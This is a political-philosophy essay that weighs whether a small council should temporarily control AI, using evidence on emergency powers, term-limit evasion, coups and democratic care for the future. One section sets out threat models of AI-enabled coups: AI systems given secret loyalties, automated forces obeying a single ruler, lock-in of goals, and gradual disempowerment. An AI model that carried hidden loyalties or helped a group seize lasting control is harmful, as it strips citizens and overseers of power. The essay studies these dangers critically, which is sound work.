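Nine out of ten constitutions contain rules for emergencies, and governments often invoke them. At least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019 (Bjørnskov and Voigt, *State of Emergency*, 2024). In early May 2020, during the Covid pandemic, 99 countries were under a state of emergency at the same time.

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, tested whether democracies are more likely to decline during states of emergency, using data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. As they explain in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), they combined records of declared emergencies with ratings by more than 3,000 country experts, and found 54 cases of a democracy eroding substantially or breaking down. After allowing for other influences, such as economic development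 and inequality, they found that a democracy was 59% more likely to decline with an emergency in force than without one. Their second edition of the paper, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), raised the figure to 75%.

That is a relative increase. If a democracy had a 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year (an invented figure), it would have a 3.5% chance in a year with an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney also report that 86% of declines that coincided with an emergency ended in democratic collapse. This figure covers only democracies in decline, so it doesn't mean 86% of emergencies lead to collapse.

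It is hard to tell how much of the decline the emergencies caused. A president who already wants to rule alone has a reason to declare an emergency, and riots might both weaken a democracy and lead to a declaration. Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, which may be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Even a real emergency can give a ruler the chance to take more power, which matters if the council defends itself by saying that its own emergency was real and its motives were good. Soon after Rafael Trujillo became president of the Dominican Republic in 1930, a hurricane struck the country. He used it as a pretext to seize bank accounts and impose martial law, and he stayed in control for decades.

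The study closest to the council's promise is Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024), which measures how long civil liberties and the quality of institutions took to return to their earlier levels after 850 emergencies. A fair share of countries recovered very rapidly, but others took a long time, and some may never have recovered in practice. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power during the emergency. This counts against the council's promise, because the council would have more power than any emergency constitution grants, though nobody can be sure that the pattern extends that far.

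Legal limits on emergency powers help less than one might hope. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or about 13%, as unlawful. An emergency counted as unlawful if the government declared it improperly, exceeded its emergency powers or kept it going past the maximum term. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies did. For the pandemic, however, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies, and that the risk was higher where the rule of law was better. So a coalition of democracies couldn't simply rely on its members to obey legal limits.

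The 2022 study also found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This may only be because each added requirement is another one a government can violate. Still, it suggests that if legislatures had to approve any extension of the council's rule, someone would need to be able to enforce that requirement. *Permanent Emergency*, a comparison of constitutions, adds that drafters have paid far more attention to how emergencies begin than to how they end.

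Even a rich and stable democracy can forget to end a state of emergency. President Truman declared one in 1950 to deal with the fighting in Korea. According to Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?*, later governments used it to justify sending troops to Vietnam, and it stayed in force until 1976. From 2015, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary deliberately kept renewing or replacing its emergencies, citing migration, then Covid, then the war in Ukraine, and often used the powers for unrelated matters. A council that took control because of unsafe AI could likewise cite rival countries, cyberattacks or unemployment as reasons to keep it.

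### Promises to leave

A council with a fixed term is also a little like a president with a term limit. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) surveys all countries with presidential term limits in their constitutions from 2000 onwards, covering 234 incumbents in 106 countries. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay in office. Outside the most secure democracies, about half tried.

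Presidents who tried to stay past their term limits mostly used legal methods. Some amended the constitution. Others got judges to interpret the limit away, brought in a new constitution that restarted the count, chose a successor they could control, or postponed elections because of supposed instability. Versteeg and colleagues found that about a third of the attempts failed. If a third of presidents try to stay and two thirds of those succeed, about 22% of all presidents who reach the limit keep power in some form.

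Military rulers are a closer match in another respect, because they take power outside the normal rules and often promise to return it. Bermeo (2016), in *Supplemental List of Coded Coups*, found such a promise in 7 of 21 coup leaders' statements from before 1989 and in 11 of 13 from after it. The end of the Cold War seems to have made such promises almost compulsory, though still unreliable. The Conversation's *Military coups in Africa* reports research finding that juntas gave up executive power in half of 32 post-coup governments between 1989 and 2017. More recently, according to an analysis in the Journal of Democracy, African coup leaders have tended to entrench themselves, although most citizens who support military intervention want the army to hand power to a new elected government.

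In the earlier example, five years of rule by the council would cut the risk of everyone permanently losing equal liberty from 20% to 10%. On these figures, a 30-year-old would gain half a year of equal liberty if the council was certain to step down. She would lose overall if the chance of the council staying forever added more than about 1.1 percentage points to the risk. A person born later would gain as long as it added less than 10 points.

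Suppose the council had the same 22% chance of overstaying as the presidents. The 30-year-old would break even if one in twenty overstays became permanent, and the person born later would break even if nearly half did. Almost no past overstays have been permanent. Dictators were overthrown, or died and left successors who were later overthrown. The case for the council therefore depends heavily on whether AI would change that.

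### Why AI could make control last

On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk-Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, banned political activity and ordered the army to seize the parliament building. He failed within a night. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* attributes his failure to a large public protest, the efforts of parliamentary staff and some hesitation within the security forces, whom Yoon needed to carry out his orders.

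Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could free a leader from this need. They describe three dangers, each of which would make the leader less likely to hand control back.

A ruler who relies on a human army has to keep enough of its members on his side, because they have their own consciences, families and career plans. AI systems could run the weapons and the offices instead, and their designers could make them obey him alone. He would then not have to worry that they might refuse an order to ignore the deadline for handing back control.

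AI systems could also have secret loyalties. Suppose the council steps down in 2035 as promised, and a new government takes over the AI systems that run the ministries and the army. If someone had secretly trained those systems to serve one of the council's members, that member might still be in charge, and the new government might find the systems' loyalty very hard to detect.

Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems and use them to plan, persuade and hack, while everybody who might resist had only the weaker public versions. In Hadshar's story, most citizens already have only the public versions.

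The table sets out the main reasons why rulers have had to give up power and how AI might weaken them.

| What rulers have depended on | How this has helped to remove them | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | They refuse to shoot, or change sides | Automated forces obey whoever controls them |
| Officials | They stall, leak documents or resign | AI systems do the work without objecting |
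| Workers and taxpayers | They strike or stop paying | AI companies supply the output and the revenue |
| Their own health | They grow old and die | AI systems keep carrying out their instructions |

The last row goes furthest beyond past experience. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve a detailed record of somebody's goals and run institutions that pursued them competently for millions of years. Exact copies of an AI system could avoid the change in goals that often occurs between a dictator and his sons.

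Nobody has to plan any of this. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence without a coup, roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes better value than people in most kinds of work, including running offices and making decisions.
2. Companies and governments that keep using people fall behind those that don't, so even reluctant ones switch.
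3. Voters and workers lose the influence they had because the economy and the state needed them.
4. Companies that profit from AI spend some of the money on shaping laws and public opinion, which helps them to replace more people.
5. Eventually people can't reverse the process, because they no longer have any means of putting pressure on the institutions that would have to change.

This could spoil even a sincere handover. The council might keep its word and hold free elections in 2035, in a country where the government no longer needed its citizens for anything. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar suggests that voters might accept so little influence because they were getting rich, and elect whoever offered them the best material benefits.

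Kulveit and colleagues' argument would also apply to shared control, so it isn't a reason to prefer several companies to one council. But it does mean that, besides returning the vote, the council would have to give citizens a continuing source of influence, such as part ownership of the AI systems or a legal power to switch them off.

AI might also make a handover more reliable. Designers could train military systems to disobey the council once its term had ended, and such systems might refuse orders more reliably than an officer who fears losing his pension. Davidson and colleagues recommend setting rules for legitimate uses of AI, enforcing them with technical measures, and giving several bodies the means to prevent a coup. But unless outsiders could prevent it, the council could retrain or replace a disobedient system. People outside the council therefore have to control the safeguard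 from the start, which makes the council's control less concentrated. A defender of the council could accept this, but the arrangement would then be much closer to ordinary divided government.

### An estimate of permanent control

Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates about a 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people will gain lasting control of humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably carry out their controllers' intentions. A group counts as in control if it can choose the long-run direction of civilisation and nobody can remove it. It also counts if it sets the goals of the AI systems that run things and then steps back.

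He thinks the two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, which he gives a 2% to 10% chance, and a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders account for about 8 of the 23 points. He thinks a company's own government would probably notice its growing power and be able to stop it.

These numbers are mostly Torges's own judgement, as he acknowledges. He gave each route a range, based partly on gut feeling and partly on a simple model whose inputs were also gut feelings, and added up the midpoints. He also assumed a 70% chance that one country gets far enough ahead to dominate all the others. Nearly every route depends on this assumption, so someone who put the chance at 35% would get a total of roughly 12%.

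Torges's 23% is useful mainly as one informed person's opinion, and it doesn't measure the chance that a temporary council would refuse to leave. His reasoning about the routes is more helpful. Project Fortress has nine council members, well under his limit of 25, and it merges a government with the country's leading AI company, which would remove the obstacle he thinks is most likely to stop a company on its own. Torges leaves out gradual disempowerment, so anyone convinced by Kulveit and colleagues should put the chance of permanent loss of control above his total.

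### Each generation's right to govern itself

If the council never gave up control, people born in 2130 might still be healthy, safe and rich. They might also have lost something, though the council would probably say it was very little.

Thomas Jefferson thought they would have lost something that was theirs by right. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, he wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but has no right to control it after death. Using French mortality tables, he calculated that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. After that, the people who had agreed to a law would no longer be a majority, so he proposed that every constitution, law and public debt expire after 19 years.

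Jefferson also considered the reply that a later generation can always repeal a law it dislikes. He didn't think this was as good as an expiry date, because factions take over public assemblies, bribery corrupts them, and people who want a change face many obstacles. The council could make the same reply about its own rule, but Jefferson's answer would be even stronger there, because the council would control the systems citizens needed to organise a repeal.

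Thomas Paine attacked the same kind of power in *Rights of Man* (1791). Edmund Burke had quoted a seventeenth-century English Parliament that promised, on behalf of its descendants, to obey the crown for ever. Paine called this "the vanity and presumption of governing beyond the grave". Unlike Jefferson, he didn't want laws to expire. He thought an old law stays in force because the living consent to it by choosing not to repeal it. By his argument, a country may keep a constitution for centuries, but AI systems may not enforce the council's decisions on people who can't repeal them, because those people aren't choosing to keep them.

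Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, makes a similar complaint about some of the people now building AI. After moving to San Francisco, she found that many of them regarded permanent rule by a benevolent AI system as one of the better outcomes. She quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who says he would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. She describes the people in this vision as "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer steer. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most people are supposed to have agreed to this arrangement.

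She criticises rule by AI, not by nine people, but the complaint about consent applies to both. The council may be even harder to defend, because its members would be ordinary people, whereas Alexander at least requires a ruler that has proved to be good. Teslo bases her account partly on conversations during three weeks in one city, so it can't show how common these views are. Many people would also be content with the bargain. Someone who has never enjoyed voting might value a long and comfortable life more than a share in deciding where civilisation goes. But they could make that choice only for themselves, and their great-grandchildren might be more like Paine.

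### Domination of later people

Some recent philosophers put the complaint in terms of domination. On the theory associated with Philip Pettit, a person is unfree if somebody else can interfere in her life whenever he likes, even if he never does. The usual example is a slave whose kind master lets her do everything she wants. She still depends on his staying kind. Citizens in 2130 would depend on the council in the same way, however rich it had made them.

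It is less clear whether people can dominate others who are born after their deaths. Ludvig Beckman's *Power and Future People's Freedom* (2016) and Corey Katz's *Neorepublicanism and the Domination of Posterity* (2017) examine this problem, and climate change is the most discussed case. People who burn coal today can greatly harm people in 2130, but they can't watch them, give them orders or threaten to make things worse if they disobey. One could reasonably call this a serious injury without calling it domination.

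Concentrated control of AI fits the idea of domination better than a warmer climate does. If the council's members have successors, those successors will be alive in 2130 and able to interfere with anyone they choose. If the members die and leave AI systems to carry out their wishes, the systems can watch citizens and respond to what they do, which a climate can't.

People writing instructions for the system in 2035 can't foresee most of what will happen a century later, so the system would constantly have to decide how their instructions applied. Citizens would live under those decisions with no way to appeal, and the system's consistency wouldn't help them much. A defender of the council might reply that a system following fixed instructions isn't a master, because it has no moods and plays no favourites, and that living under it would be more like living with gravity. That reply would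 be fair if the instructions covered every case.

### Entrenched rights

Every generation binds the next to some extent. Children don't choose their language, the layout of their cities or which species died out before they were born. Madison made several objections of this kind in his 1790 reply to Jefferson. He pointed out that some debts pay for things that mainly benefit later generations, such as defeating an invader, so it is fair for those generations to help repay them. He also thought that if all laws expired on the same date, nobody would know what their property was worth as that date approached.

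Earlier people sometimes bind later ones in ways that are clearly good. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abandon human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. There was good reason for this, because in 1933 Hitler's government had used an emergency decree to suspend civil liberties, and the decree stayed in force until 1945. Rawls also had some sympathy for entrenchment. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he suggested that an amendment repealing the First Amendment and establishing a state religion might be invalid even if it followed the correct procedure, because two centuries of practice had limited what could count as an amendment.

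The council could argue that it would do the same thing more reliably. It could instruct its AI systems to prevent slavery and torture permanently, and it is hard to feel sorry for a later generation that is stopped from bringing back slavery.

Rules like Germany's, though, mostly protect later people's ability to govern themselves. They stop a majority from abolishing elections but leave it free to change taxes, schools and almost everything else. A permanent council would take those decisions away. The German rules also depend on living judges, officials and voters continuing to think the rules are worth obeying, whereas an AI system could enforce a rule after everyone had stopped believing in it. The Basic Law even says that it will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution.

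This matters because the people who entrench a rule can be wrong. In March 1861, trying to prevent a civil war, the United States Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred Congress from abolishing slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and in 1865 the country adopted an amendment that abolished slavery. If, for example, the council decided in 2035 how people should treat digital minds, it might make as bad a mistake, and its AI systems could prevent anyone from correcting it.

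## Whether political equality serves later generations badly

Elected governments make lasting mistakes too, and the leaders of Project Fortress could point out that many of these harm people who can't vote yet. If voters reliably neglect the future, giving everyone now alive an equal say may protect later generations poorly, and those generations might do better under a few people who look further ahead.

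### Why voters neglect the future

Democracies have a bias towards the living. Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, calls this presentism and finds four causes. People want benefits soon, and a democratic government is supposed to respond to what people want. Defenders of democracy since Mill have justified the vote by saying that each person is the safest guardian of her own interests, but people born in 2130 can't guard theirs today. Politicians hold office for a limited time, so even well-meaning ones try to get results before they leave. Older voters are numerous enough to win policies that favour them. Thompson's example is Social Security, the American state pension, which supports retired people by taxing younger workers, who can't expect as good a return when they retire.

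Later voters can't undo the depletion of an oilfield the way they can repeal a bad tax. Thompson thinks political damage can last as long, because once citizens begin to lose confidence in their form of government, that confidence may be impossible to restore.

John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, add that elected officials usually look only two to five years ahead, and that estimates of a law's cost usually cover no more than a decade. Voters can see how the economy did last year but know little about how it will do in twenty years, so they tend to judge a government by its recent results. They also have reason to distrust long-term promises, because the next government can cancel a plan and spend the money on something else.

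An advocate of the council could also appeal to democratic theory. Barrett and Schmidt report that the philosopher John Halstead has argued that nearly all major theories of democracy allow people to use whatever procedure gets better results when enough is at stake. The advocate would say that enough is surely at stake if AI could end humanity or permanently determine its future, and would conclude that a far-sighted few should decide.

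Thompson sees some benefit in presentism. He says democracies are less likely than other governments to sacrifice a whole generation for a distant goal, because they have to pay attention to living citizens. Voters who resist a carbon tax out of impatience would, for the same reason, resist a ruler who wanted them to live in poverty for the sake of people born in 2200.

### When a democrat may defy the voters

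Rawls considers a public that understands the choice and still saves too little. He says a government can't override the public's clearly expressed decision "without ceasing to be democratic". He also thinks giving governments this power "would normally lead to a greater injustice on balance".

But Rawls doesn't think a decision is just because voters made it. He treats democracy as imperfect procedural justice, a fair procedure that can still give the wrong result, as a properly run trial can convict an innocent person. Voters may do irreversible damage to later generations that another form of government might have prevented. "There is nothing sacrosanct about the public decision concerning the level of savings", he writes, and the absence of the people the decision injures makes it "all the more open to question".

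A democrat may therefore resist such a decision, for instance by civil disobedience or conscientious refusal. Rawls even says she may "as a government official try to circumvent it". The council might cite this and say it is circumventing a reckless public.

But Rawls says that a person stops being a democrat if she thinks some other form of government would be better and works to bring it about. Suppose an official delays a permit for a mine that would poison a river for centuries. Voters can still elect a government that dismisses her and issues the permit. The council would take that power from voters on every important question about AI, so it goes well beyond what Rawls allows.

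Rawls gives voters the final say partly because he thinks the electorate is "more likely to be correct than a government empowered to override its wishes". The council could dispute this factual claim. Even if it were right, it would still have to respect the basic liberties and show that no less unequal arrangement would be enough. If it were wrong, its argument would fail even for someone who cared only about later generations.

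### Would a small group look further ahead?

People born in 2130 will have chosen neither the council nor today's voters, and they go unrepresented either way. They also can't punish anyone who claims to speak for them. As Thompson points out, their representatives will be gone before some of them are born. So the council has to show that its members would have better information or motives than voters.

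| Cause of short-sightedness | Effect on an elected government | Would the council escape it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor information about the distant future | Fairly certain benefits now beat uncertain ones later | Partly, but it could share its forecasts with voters |
| Impatience, and partiality to people one knows | Voters favour themselves and their families | No |
| The next election | Ministers want visible results within a few years | Yes, but it has rivals to beat and its own position to protect |
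| Promises that don't bind successors | A later government can cancel a long-term plan | Only if nobody can remove it |

The council's best argument is in the bottom row. A ruler who expects to govern for fifty years has some reason to plan for fifty years. But a council that promises to step down in five years can't consistently make this argument, because its members would have about as long in power as an elected government. They could say that duty would make them look ahead, but elected politicians could say the same.

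Voters' mistakes are also easier to correct. If voters cut spending on AI safety in 2030, a different majority can restore it in 2034, including people who were fourteen at the time of the cut. If the council makes the same mistake, correcting it depends on the council noticing and admitting it.

Thompson also observes that the further ahead we look, the less we can predict from today's borders who will live where. A country's citizens in the distant future are as likely to descend from people who now live abroad as from its present citizens. This counts against a national council, because a Nigerian would have as good a claim to speak for those future Americans as the Americans on the council would.

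A large electorate may make better decisions than the council, even if the council's members are experts. Barrett and Schmidt discuss a relevant result, the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose 1,001 citizens choose between two policies, and each judges independently with a 55% chance of picking the better one. A majority of them will pick the better policy about 99.9% of the time. A majority of nine experts who also judge independently, and are each right 70% of the time, will do so only about 90% of the time.

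If each citizen has only a 45% chance of being right, the result reverses and the majority picks the better policy less than 0.1% of the time. Presentism could easily cause this reversal on questions about saving, because it biases everyone in the same direction. The theorem also assumes that citizens judge independently, which they wouldn't if they all consulted the same AI adviser. Barrett and Schmidt add that even experts may know little about how to improve the distant future, which would make a wide range of opinions more useful. The theorem could therefore support either side, and the record of actual governments is a better guide.

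### How democracies and autocracies have treated the future

If democracies badly neglected investment, they ought to grow more slowly than autocracies. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) found that democracy increases growth. They studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, and their measure recorded 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes back.

Countries often become democratic during a slump, so simply comparing income before and after the change would be misleading. Acemoglu and colleagues instead used three methods. The first adjusted for each country's lasting characteristics and recent income. The second adjusted for how likely each country was to become democratic, given its recent income. The third relied on democracy's tendency to spread in regional waves, which have less to do with any one country's economic prospects. With all three, they estimated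 that a country that becomes democratic is about 20% to 25% richer per person after 25 years than it would otherwise have been, which is less than one percentage point of extra growth a year. The gain seemed to come partly from more investment and better schooling and health care, though the evidence on causes was less clear.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, used the same data but let the effect of democracy differ from country to country, and found an average gain of about 10%. He also found that the estimate based on regional waves lost statistical significance when he dropped between 3% and 7% of the observations, while his own estimate held up until he dropped at least a third. Even the lower figure does not support the idea that democracies give up growth.

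But Rawls doesn't ask for growth as such. *Free to Squander?* (de Soysa, Bailey and Neumayer, 2004) used a measure closer to his idea of saving, the World Bank's genuine savings rate. The rate starts with net national saving, which is mostly investment in things like buildings and machines. It adds spending on education, then subtracts the natural resources a country uses up and the damage from its carbon dioxide emissions. The figures in this example are invented percentages of national income.

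| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Net national saving | 18 | 12 |
| Education spending | +3 | +5 |
| Natural resources used up | −12 | −3 |
| Damage from carbon dioxide | −2 | −1 |
| Genuine saving | 7 | 13 |

Country A builds more factories than Country B, but largely by using up its oil, and it adds less to its total capital. De Soysa and colleagues examined up to 129 countries between 1975 and 2000 and found that more democratic countries tended to resemble Country B. The more democratic countries invested less in manufactured capital, but they spent more on education, caused less carbon dioxide damage and used up fewer resources per unit of output. Their overall genuine savings rate was higher. The pattern held for four measures of democracy and among developing countries alone.

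The measure counts spending on schools rather than what children learn, and it lets a new factory offset the loss of a forest. It also leaves out just institutions, so a country could have a high rate while its courts and elections got worse.

Public debt fits Thompson's account of presentism better. *Do democracies save and consolidate easier?* reports that democracies have done much better than autocracies at avoiding national bankruptcy, but no better at reducing their public and foreign debts.

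In *Doing Justice to the Future*, the scientist Jamie McQuilkin tries to measure "intergenerational solidarity" directly, defining it as investments or sacrifices intended to sustain or increase the well-being of future generations. The index combines nine national statistics, including forest loss, savings, child mortality and the number of primary pupils per teacher. A later version uses ten and scores 122 countries from 1 to 100. In openDemocracy's *To solve the climate crisis, we need more democracy, not less*, the philosopher Roman Krznaric compares these scores with ratings of democracy. The 60 democracies average 60 points and the 62 autocracies average 42. Democracies hold 21 of the top 25 places, and autocracies 21 of the bottom 25. But China ranks 25th, ahead of Britain at 45th and the United States at 62nd.

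National statistics can't show what anyone intended, though. Nepal is among the highest scorers, but its small carbon footprint probably owes more to poverty than to concern for future generations. Wealth could also explain part of the gap between democracies and autocracies, since richer countries can afford more teachers and better hospitals. The *Intergenerational Solidarity Index* website acknowledges that wealth may explain a similar link between high scores and stable government.

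None of these studies tests the council's claim exactly, because no past autocracy had AI systems that could outthink its officials, and the democracies in the data mostly fall short of Rawls's standard of political equality. But the evidence counts against the general belief that rulers care more for the future once voters can't remove them. Barrett and Schmidt note that even defenders of authoritarian climate policy often admit that existing authoritarian governments have poor environmental records.

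The council might reply that it would be a well-run autocracy. De Soysa and colleagues cite research suggesting that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies, so that well-run autocracies grow faster than democracies and badly run ones much more slowly. Citizens would have to guess which kind they would get, and couldn't replace the council if they guessed wrong.

### Saving for the future under equal political power

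Norway's voters have left a great deal of oil and gas money unspent. The state puts this income into a fund that invests abroad, and governments have agreed to spend, over time, only about as much as the fund's expected return after inflation.

Suppose a fund of 1,000 units earns 2% a year after inflation. A government that spends 20 units a year will leave every later generation the full 1,000. A government that spends 50 units a year will empty the fund in its 26th year, so a child born when the spending began would have nothing left of it by age 26. Spending only the return turns oil, which only a few generations can burn, into capital that each generation need only maintain. This is close to what Rawls asks of a society in the steady-state stage.

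Norway's parliament may spend more in a bad year, and it could abandon the rule by an ordinary vote. The fund therefore depends on successive majorities choosing to keep it. Norway isn't a model in every respect. It ranks 26th in the solidarity index, one place behind China, mainly because it produces oil and gas.

A democracy could treat income from AI in the same way, perhaps by acquiring shares in AI companies and spending only the returns. It would be wise to set this up while the government still depended on its citizens. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. De Soysa and colleagues describe research on the "resource curse", in which unaccountable governments extract resources fast and waste the proceeds. A government that lived on revenue from Apex might do the same.

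Other countries have appointed officials to represent future generations. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales advises public bodies, reviews their decisions and makes recommendations, but can't overrule them. The first commissioner opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government later dropped it. Cost was among the government's reasons, so it is hard to say how much her opposition mattered.

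From 2008, Hungary had an independent commissioner for future generations who investigated complaints about environmental harm. In 2012 Orbán's government merged the office into a general ombudsman's, where a less independent deputy took over the work. A similar office in Israel lasted from 2001 to 2006. John and MacAskill conclude that bodies with a veto or similar powers are currently too partisan to survive an election cycle. But Orbán's government was weakening many independent bodies at the time, so the Hungarian office may have suffered more from concentrated power than from short-sighted voters.

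John and MacAskill suggest starting with bodies that only advise, such as research offices inside government that are free to choose their own subjects. The US Congress had a similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. In a 1990 survey, 91% of congressional staff called its reports useful or very useful, and one analysis credited its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion. Congress abolished it anyway, so bodies without a veto can be abolished too.

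Another proposal is a permanent futures assembly, for which the government would choose 50 to 250 citizens by lot. They would be well paid, serve for about two years and advise on long-term questions. John and MacAskill knew of no country that had tried this, but Ireland's 100-member Citizens' Assembly, which began in 2016, gives some idea of the possible effects. Its discussions led to a referendum on removing the constitutional ban on abortion and helped shape the country's climate plan.

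They also propose that any bill with significant long-term effects should come with a published estimate of those effects. Politicians could still ignore an unfavorable estimate, but they would have to do so in public. A British bill of 2020 would have made public bodies consider people living at least 25 years in the future.

Their boldest idea, which they call speculative, is an upper house of parliament that would represent only future generations. Its members would mostly be citizens chosen by lot, and no bill could become law without the house's consent. The members' pensions would depend on how well things had gone some decades later, perhaps as judged by the house's members at that time, who would know that a later house would judge them in turn.

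A lottery gives every citizen the same chance of a seat, so it fits political equality much better than a council of executives and officials. John and MacAskill suggest that the upper house might reserve some seats for experts, which would make it fit less well. It could also block laws that most living people wanted, although the lower house could block its proposals too.

Thompson doubts that special representatives of the future belong in a legislature. Nobody can say how many seats future people should have, and people alive now would have to choose who fills them. Under one proposal, members of environmental groups would get two votes each and everyone else would get one. He prefers trustees outside the legislature, partly modelled on the tribunes who protected the common people of ancient Rome. The trustees might have the power to make lawmakers consider a proposal, but they would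 have the narrow task of trying to ensure that later citizens had "at least as much capacity for collective decision making" as citizens have now.

Thompson asks only that we preserve later generations' ability to govern themselves, because we can't know what people will want in 2130 but can be fairly sure that they will need some way of deciding together. Rawls could accept this aim, because it treats just institutions as the main thing to pass on. A council that left people rich but unable to change their government would fail by Thompson's standard.

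### Keeping up with AI

These institutions work slowly. Ireland held its abortion referendum two years after its assembly began. A futures assembly could spend its two-year term studying AI systems that companies replace before it reports. The problem may get worse as AI speeds up the development of new models.

But a democracy can act quickly if it has decided in advance who may act. South Korea's parliament met and voted against President Yoon's martial law within hours. A legislature could let a regulator halt a dangerous training run at once, with the halt ending after thirty days unless lawmakers voted to extend it. The regulator could act about as fast as the council, and voters would keep the final say. This would work only if the regulator could see what the companies were doing and lawmakers passed the law before it was needed. Lawmakers might not pass it in time, which is a better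 reason to worry about democracies than their slowness in an emergency.

Slower bodies would still be useful for questions that nobody has to settle within a month, such as who should own the most capable systems or what rights digital minds should have. A futures assembly could spend two years on either question, provided that nobody made an answer permanent in the meantime.

Fast progress in AI also weakens the complaint about voters. Thompson separates presentism from ordinary imprudence, in which people neglect their own later interests. If a dangerous system might arrive within ten years, most of the people it threatens are already alive, and many of them can vote. They may still ignore the danger, but a politician can appeal to their own safety and their children's, which is much harder when the harm begins in 2200. Presentism remains a serious problem when a decision brings benefits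 now and does most of its harm after today's voters are dead. Giving permanent control of AI to a council that promised quick prosperity could be such a decision.
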